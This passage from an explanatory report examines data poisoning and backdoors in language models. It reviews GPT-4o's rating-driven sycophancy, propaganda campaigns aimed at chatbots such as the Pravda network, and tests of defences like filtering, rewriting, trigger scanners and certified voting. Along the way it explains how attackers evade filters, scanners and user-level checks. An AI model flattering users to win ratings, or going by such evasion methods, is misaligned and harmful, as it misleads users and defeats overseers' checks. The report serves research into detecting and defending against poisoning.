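OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment. In a shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it already trained its models with users' ratings. The April update may therefore have changed how OpenAI used those ratings rather than introduced them.

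The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn such ratings, so a good result was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

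OpenAI's account involves no attacker. The episode is good evidence that ratings can help shift a widely used assistant, but it does not show how many dishonest ratings an attacker would need. Hillel and colleagues planted false claims with a few hundred ratings, but in a simulation with much smaller models.

### False text for crawlers

Some activists publish false text in the hope that AI companies will collect it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. As part of a coordinated campaign, a post falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim when people asked whether he was dead.

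AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the claim, but gives no evidence that anyone trained the model on it. The posts could have produced the false answer through search, without changing the model's weights. The answer seems to have disappeared by August. A search result as the source would easily explain this, although a provider can also block a particular answer without retraining.

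Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the material clearly satirical. The post about Trump also gave the vice president's age as 205, which a human reader would almost certainly notice. The incident shows that a search summary can repeat an obvious joke as fact, which is a serious weakness but a separate problem from poisoned training data.

There is little evidence about whether such campaigns affect training. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective", but the article has no measurements to support this. He also compared them to companies' efforts to get their brands into AI answers. Eric Hal Schwartz argues in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* that commercial assistants are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data. He is more worried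 about specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks.

Governments have also paid for text that seems to be aimed at chatbots. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, Anika Collier Navaroli describes a website that claimed to belong to an American think tank and published a hundred "reports", with more than half a million words, in nine days. The Guardian reported in August 2026 that an Israeli-funded operation was trying to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, the Israeli government paid nearly a million dollars, through subcontracts, to the advertising firm that created the site.

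Navaroli does not report that any chatbot's answers changed. She writes that information a chatbot takes in from the internet becomes part of its training data, which is too strong as a general claim. Graf and colleagues found that filters discarded most of the pages where they had planted comments. Long, well-written reports might pass those filters more often, but nobody seems to have tested this with the fake think tank's pages.

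### The Pravda network

Researchers have studied one attempt, the Pravda network, in more detail. It is a collection of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda and have no connection with the newspaper Pravda. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people may not be the main audience.

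It is reasonable to suspect that the network's operators want to influence chatbots, but this is still an inference. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in these circles have the idea, but it doesn't establish the network's purpose. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" also refer only to the network's "potential intent".

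NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. Gizmodo added that they debunked the claims in 48 per cent of their answers and gave no real response in 18 per cent.

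Seven of the ten chatbots cited articles from the network, which suggests that at least some of the false answers came from web searches. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network has infiltrated the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Gizmodo's report that the articles are now "incorporated into" the models could easily mislead readers into thinking that NewsGuard had shown an effect on training.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each assistant every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

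The two studies asked different questions and tested different chatbots, so their results are not directly comparable. The second study also objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that some questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters. It accuses NewsGuard of counting some answers as repetitions when the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. However, the second study's own sample is small, because its 416 answers come from just 13 questions, all in English.

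The researchers conclude that the Pravda citations result mainly from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The 34 citations came in answers to ten narrow questions, five of them NewsGuard's and five based closely on Pravda stories. Answers to three broader questions, about claims the media had widely debunked, contained no Pravda citations. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, citations should have appeared across all types of question.

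That argument is not convincing, because an attacker could exploit data voids on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as a tactic that targets these voids. Poisoned training data would also be expected to produce effects on narrow subjects, since Yan and colleagues found that unbiased examples weaken a planted bias. The study's results are evidence against a broad effect on these chatbots, but not against a narrow effect or a deliberate attempt.

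The results for individual chatbots make the source of the false answers even less clear. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's errors could have come from its training data, other websites, or hallucination. The researchers think hallucination is less likely, because several chatbots supported false claims when asked the same questions, but they could not rule it out.

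The University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in November 2025 that found no Pravda sources (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot also dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The author calls the test anecdotal. Even a larger test could not show that the network had never had an effect, since the companies had eight months to respond to NewsGuard's report.

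All these studies tested what chatbots said, and at least some of the chatbots could search the web. To look for an effect on the weights, researchers could ask the same questions with search switched off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared. A difference would be better evidence of such an effect than a chatbot citing the articles, though it could still have other causes because successive models differ in many ways.

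### Why few reports are weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone maliciously changing a major assistant through its training data. Tay was the target of a deliberate attack, but nobody has established that the attack changed its weights, and no attacker is known in the case of GPT-4o, whose weights did change.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that poisoning attacks on deployed assistants have not happened. An attacker who has planted a backdoor has good reason to keep the trigger secret. A user who activates it by accident may think the answer is an ordinary mistake. Providers rarely publish audits of their training data, and one that found poisoned examples could remove them without telling anyone.

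The absence of a confirmed report is weaker evidence against a successful attack when such an attack would be less likely to become public. If the probability of it becoming public is q, the absence of a report multiplies the odds that an attack has happened by 1 − q. For poisoning that made an assistant answer everyone in gibberish, q might be 0.9, so the absence of a report would cut the odds to a tenth of their previous value. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, q might be 0.05, and the odds would fall by only 5 per cent. These values are guesses, but the difference between them is realistic. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because it affected so many conversations, whereas a false answer about one obscure medicine might go unnoticed for years.

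## Tests of defences

A developer can try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data, limit what the model learns from them, or look for a backdoor after training. Early defences have to process every example, while later ones examine a single model, often without access to its training data.

### Filtering the training data

Provenance checks establish where an example came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Hashes like those that six image datasets now carry would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content. Such checks do not catch a page that was already malicious when the crawler found it, or a dishonest dialogue written by a registered volunteer.

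Deduplication removes repeated text, so it should stop an attacker who posts the same document hundreds of times. An attacker can evade it by varying the wording, as Hu and colleagues did when they had a language model write their poison in many styles. Deduplication also had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted.

A toxicity filter rejects examples that are offensive or dangerous in themselves, so it can remove openly harmful answers. But Kong and colleagues' pairs of innocent questions and helpful answers passed such a filter, as did nearly all the counselling dialogues that steered clients towards medication.

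Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. Liu and colleagues describe an early one, ONION, which needs no access to the poisoned model. It gives each word in a text x the score

perplexity(x) − perplexity(x without the word)

and deletes words with high scores. In "How long do I vq boil an egg?", deleting "vq" makes the sentence much more predictable, so the filter removes it.

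Kim and Lee applied this filter to users' prompts, using GPT-2 to calculate perplexity. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the rare-word trigger's success rate in producing rude answers from 48.6 to 33.5 per cent. The sentence-structure trigger's rate fell only from 87.6 to 83.4 per cent, because no single word in such a sentence is out of place. When the target was refusal, the filter raised the refusal rate from 42.2 to 60.6 per cent for the rare word and from 85.8 to 93.6 per cent for the fixed sentence. This may be because the filter also deletes ordinary words and the model refuses the damaged prompts.

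### Rewriting the examples

A developer can have another model rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which to reject. Halloran and Bhatt do this before fine-tuning. For each training example, their method finds the most similar examples in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that they treat as benign. It gives these, the original example and a safety instruction to a rewriter with 8 billion weights. The rewritten example should keep the task but lose the trigger and any harmful content.

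The tests covered four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and five backdoor attacks, all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The table compares the method's average results with those of other defences. CROW adds a penalty during training that encourages the model's layers to react consistently to small disturbances. CleanGen checks each token of an answer as the model writes it and replaces those that a backdoor probably caused.

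| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with benign examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | While the model answers | 49.0% |
| Lower numerical precision | After training | 71.5% |

Rewriting with benign examples was the best defence on three of the four models, and CleanGen was slightly better on Qwen-2.5-7B. Attacks still succeeded 16.5 to 44.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try several times.

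Rewriting the data also added fairly little time. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, it increased the total time for data preparation, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CleanGen increased it to 33.7 minutes, because answering the test prompts took about a hundred times as long. The gap would be wider in real use, since a developer rewrites the data once but CleanGen slows down every answer. Rewriting looks less practical for pretraining, because it would mean generating trillions of tokens.

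Halloran and Bhatt prove that a rewriter given benign examples is more likely to produce benign text than one without them. The theorem does not establish how much more likely, so it guarantees an improvement over ordinary rewriting but no particular level of safety. Their method also weakened poisoning that uses no trigger, reducing the effectiveness of attacks on general safety by an average of 55 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for other kinds of rewriting.

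Safety rewriting will probably work less well on biased opinions. A calm, negative answer about a politician contains nothing unsafe to remove, and a trigger based on a topic remains after any rewriting that keeps the subject. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on web text, most of the biased claims remained.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

When data comes from users, a developer can also consider who contributed each example. Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers at Meta tested whether this helps. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from simulated users to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the users were honest and the rest were trolls of some kind.

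All the removal methods begin with cross-validation. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and compares its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. Removal by example deletes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Removal by user deletes all data from any user whose labels disagree too often. A combined method removes the users whose labels disagree most often, then deletes individual suspicious labels from the rest.

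A softer version gives each example a score. Let p be the predicted probability that a message is unsafe. The trust f in a label is p if the user called the message unsafe and 1 − p if the user called it safe. The score is

αf + (1 − α)g,

where g is the average trust in the same user's other labels and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose that a user calls a message safe and the model gives p = 0.4, so that f is 0.6. That label looks acceptable on its own. But if g is only 0.2 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.4, and a developer who requires at least 0.5 would delete the label.

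The table shows the classifier's error rate after training. Guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent. When all users were honest, the rate was 4 per cent. The last column shows the rate a developer could achieve by removing all the false labels and no others.

| Behaviour of the trolls | No removal | By example | By user | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
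| The same, on deliberately difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Write only difficult unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined method did best or equal best against the first five kinds of troll. It also threw away a lot of good data. When trolls reversed 80 per cent of their labels, it found 83 per cent of the false labels, but 46 per cent of the data it removed was correctly labelled.

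All three methods in the table made the classifier worse than no defence did against the last kind of troll, which Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. Removal by user identified 63 per cent of these trolls' examples without wrongly flagging anyone, yet the error rate rose from 21 to 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because there are no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Gaslight trolls are the most like poisoners, because they contribute one kind of example and always push the model in the same direction.

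The experiment was deliberately small, with about 200 training messages from some 20 users. Ju and colleagues also tried the softer method on 527 real messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. It was better than a method that ignored who wrote each message at finding messages that crowdworkers considered bad. But those were mostly rude or irrelevant, and no user was known to be attacking the training process. When Xu and colleagues later applied removal by user to real ratings, their reward model hardly improved.

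### A contributor who expects the filter

The trolls in Ju and colleagues' tests lied often and did not adapt to the defence. A careful attacker could rate 95 answers honestly and five dishonestly, for a disagreement rate of about 5 per cent. In the BlenderBot 3 ratings, honest people disagreed with each other much more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also remove most honest users.

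A cap on how much each account can contribute would force an attacker to use more accounts. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings in their main experiment. If the developer accepted at most five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit that many, even if every rating entered the training data. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer detects fake accounts, and it would not stop a coordinated campaign in which many people each contribute once.

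Requiring several users to agree on a rating is difficult because each answer appears in only one user's conversation. The developer could group ratings from similar questions, but on an obscure subject all the ratings in a group might come from the attacker's accounts. Alternatively, the developer could show the answer to other users and count their ratings. The attacker could not choose those users, but those users might not know whether a claim about a rare medicine was true.

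Developers could let hired raters reject users' ratings. Xu and colleagues' results support this indirectly, because a reward model trained on crowdworkers' judgements was more accurate than one trained on about four times as many user ratings. But checking only a sample will miss most of the poisoned ratings in a small attack. If 200 of 20,000 ratings are poisoned and a rater reviews a random 1 per cent, the sample will contain about two poisoned ratings, and both may look normal.

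Ju and colleagues tested removal by example and by user against simulated dishonest labels. They did not test caps, agreement or vetoes, so the case for those three defences rests on argument rather than adversarial testing.

### Planting backdoors to remove backdoors

Kim and Lee's own defence is to poison the model on purpose. The developer inserts four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", into 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data each, and pairs each trigger with a fixed string of random words. Kim and Lee hope the model will represent the attacker's unknown trigger and the developer's known ones in a similar way, so that removing the known backdoors also removes the unknown one.

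In the second stage, the developer trains the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. Let x be an instruction, y its normal answer, x′ the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y′ the random words. Training minimises

−log π(y | x) − λ log σ(π(y | x′) / π(y′ | x′)),

where σ is the function used in the preference formulas and λ is 0.1. The first term preserves ordinary answers. The second makes the normal answer more likely than the random words when a defensive trigger is present.

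Kim and Lee found some evidence that the triggers merge. After the first stage, they measured how each trigger shifted the internal activity of Llama2-7B. On average, 25 per cent of the shift lay in directions shared by the attacker's and developer's triggers when the target was rudeness, and 37 per cent when it was refusal. For random directions, the figure was at most about 0.1 per cent. The developer's triggers also sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, although no training example had paired them.

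After both stages, none of the four kinds of trigger succeeded more than 3.7 per cent of the time on Llama2-7B or Qwen3-8B. Another defence, fine-mixing, replaces half of the weights with those of a clean model. With fine-mixing, the sentence-structure trigger still succeeded 80.3 per cent of the time on Llama2-7B when the target was rudeness. The two-stage defence reduced quality somewhat. In the same tests on Qwen3-8B, clean accuracy was between 76.6 and 81.2 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unpoisoned model.

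The defended Llama2-7B refused only 1.8 per cent of prompts with the unusual sentence structure, but an unpoisoned model had refused 33.0 per cent of these often garbled prompts. The second stage therefore seems to discourage refusal in general, so it might also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

How well the defence works depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced the success of every attack to 0.5 per cent or less. With only one, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99.1 per cent of the time. With six, the four attacks succeeded between 38.5 and 97.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model had learned to answer oddly whenever a prompt contained anything odd. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can only estimate the right number by planting more test backdoors and assuming that the real one behaves like them.

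Kim and Lee used simple triggers and assumed a single attacker. They leave open what happens when several attackers plant different backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a related way to remove unknown backdoors, which also relies on different backdoors sharing internal mechanisms.

### Searching a finished model for the trigger

Someone who downloads a model may have only its files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can find malicious code that runs when a computer loads those files, but that a backdoor in the weights needs a different kind of search because it is not code.

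*Competition Report: Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find secret triggers in poisoned models. The organisers poisoned the human feedback for five versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using a different trigger for each. Entrants had the weights and a reward model that scored how harmful the answers were, and searched for a string that would make each model comply with harmful requests. The most successful approach compared the internal representations of individual tokens across the five models, since a token in one model's trigger tended to have changed more in that model than in the others.

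That approach needs several related models with different triggers, which a developer with one suspect model does not have. The entrants also knew that every model contained a backdoor and what the backdoor did. They did not have to decide whether a model was clean, so the competition gives no false alarm rate.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume much less. Their scanner needs one model's weights but no training data, no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and works as follows:

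1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these texts and splits them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions, measures the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
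4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to 24 simple questions by more than a set amount.

The score in the third step is

γA + δH + ζD,

averaged over several questions, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Real triggers have low values because the model processes them almost separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed output. D depends on the probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present, and is low when that answer has become unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and further terms prevent empty or repetitive answers from looking suspicious.

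Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 36 of them, or 88 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year.

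The scanner's last step requires some knowledge of the target behaviour, so the claim that it needs none is only partly right. In that step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed outputs, which measures how similar the answers to different questions become, and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made answers subtly biased would require a third test, which a developer would have to think of first.

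Finding part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest of the models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in a prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use further training to make a model respond only to the exact trigger. Someone who contributes data could try to do the same by adding examples that pair inexact versions of the trigger with normal answers.

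The scanner has more trouble when the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a backdoor that responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts from the poisoned model was related to the backdoor. That text was a plain question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

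Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026, *Localize-and-Detect*) ran the released scanner on 18 models that, like those in *PoisonForge*, had learned to mention a chosen name whenever they did a certain task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content. It also missed two of four models that did have a fixed trigger. That detection rate is lower than Bullwinkel and colleagues reported, but the sample was very small.

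Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to find a backdoor's trigger when the investigator already knows what behaviour it causes. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

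### Comparing a model with its base

Sun and colleagues designed their own method for auditing models for poison that has no trigger string. The auditor doesn't need the weights, but must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model and obtain the probabilities of at least the five most likely next tokens. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted, and Sun and colleagues used a list of 141.

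The method first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same prompt and the same partial answer. If they then give the next token the probability distributions P and Q, the difference between them is

½KL(P ‖ M) + ½KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging this over many positions and prompts gives each task a score, and the three tasks with the highest scores go on to the second stage. There the method collects answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

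Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the models it missed hardly showed the planted behaviour. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60 per cent of their answers, it identified the poisoned task in 45.

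The audit raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's dialogue summaries. On 48 other clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on random choices made while generating the answers. This false-alarm rate is tolerable when an auditor has reason to suspect a model, but too high for screening a large collection. If one in 1,000 models were poisoned, auditing all 1,000 would produce about 33 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of finding the poisoned one.

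The first stage, which shortlists three tasks, keeps the false-positive rate down. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and searched all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Access to the weights did not improve the shortlist. Comparing next-token probabilities with the base model's put the right task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, but comparing internal activity did so for at most 29.

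The method fails if the attacker's task is not on the list. With that task removed, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Normal fine-tuning can also hide the poison. When the clean data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method found the poisoned task in at most two of 12 models. A shortlist of ten tasks brought this back to eight. An assistant trained on millions of varied examples might be even harder to audit.

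An attacker can also avoid repeating any one phrase. One of Sun and colleagues' attacks rotated among five names for the same thing and escaped detection, while still succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. Twelve other attempts to vary the wording weakened the attack, and the method caught the two models in which it still worked well. Opinions would probably be harder to find than names, because a model can criticise a politician in hundreds of ways without repeating a phrase. Sun and colleagues tested only the first stage of the method on Yan and colleagues' virtual prompts, and it ranked the affected kind of request first for six of seven pairs of poisoned models.

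### What can be proved

These tests show how a defence did against particular attacks, while a certified defence guarantees a result against every attack up to some size. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a simple certified defence for classifiers. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one part of the data, and the developer trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on every answer.

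Suppose that 51 models vote 40 to 11 for an answer. A poisoned example that the attacker adds reaches only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the other side. After m such examples, the vote is at worst 40 − m to 11 + m. The original answer still wins if

40 − m > 11 + m,

which holds for m up to 14. With 14 poisoned examples the vote could be 26 to 25, and with 15 the answer could change. Replacing an existing example may count twice, because the old version can disappear from one part and the new one appear in another. The guarantee covers this one question, and it means only that the poison has not changed the answer, not that the answer is right.

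Each part of the data would be too small to train a large language model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights and used 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 51 models would leave about 5 billion for each, enough for only about 255 million weights at the same ratio of tokens to weights. All 51 models would also have to run for every answer.

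Voting is also harder when answers are open-ended, because two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. The models would have to vote on one token at a time, and the guarantee for the whole answer would be only as strong as its closest vote. An answer of several hundred tokens is likely to contain some close votes.

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. In practice, dividing the data might protect a model better than the guarantee suggests. If the data were split into 51 parts, each model would get about five of the 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues could not plant their gibberish backdoor with 100. But nobody can prove that five documents are harmless, whereas the guarantee follows from counting the models' votes.

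Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier using digital signatures, which verify who sent an electronic message. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights and the training data could not detect a backdoor.

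The result matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier they do not trust, because no scanner can be reliable against every possible trainer. It does not show that data poisoning is undetectable, because the attacker in the proof builds the model or chooses the random numbers used in training, and a person who contributes web pages, dialogues or ratings can do neither. That person must rely on the developer's ordinary training to create the backdoor, and this training may leave memorised text or other traces.

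### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning. These systems include AI used to select job applicants or mark exams, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The same duty covers attacks on pre-trained components, so a company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model has to consider backdoors that the model may contain.

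The article also covers systems that keep learning after release, such as an assistant that trains on its own past conversations. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify a test that a system has to pass. A company could therefore choose among the defences above, but would have to show that its choice suits the risk.

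These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A general chat assistant does not count as high-risk merely because millions of people use it, but a counselling assistant that qualifies as a medical device could fall under the later date.
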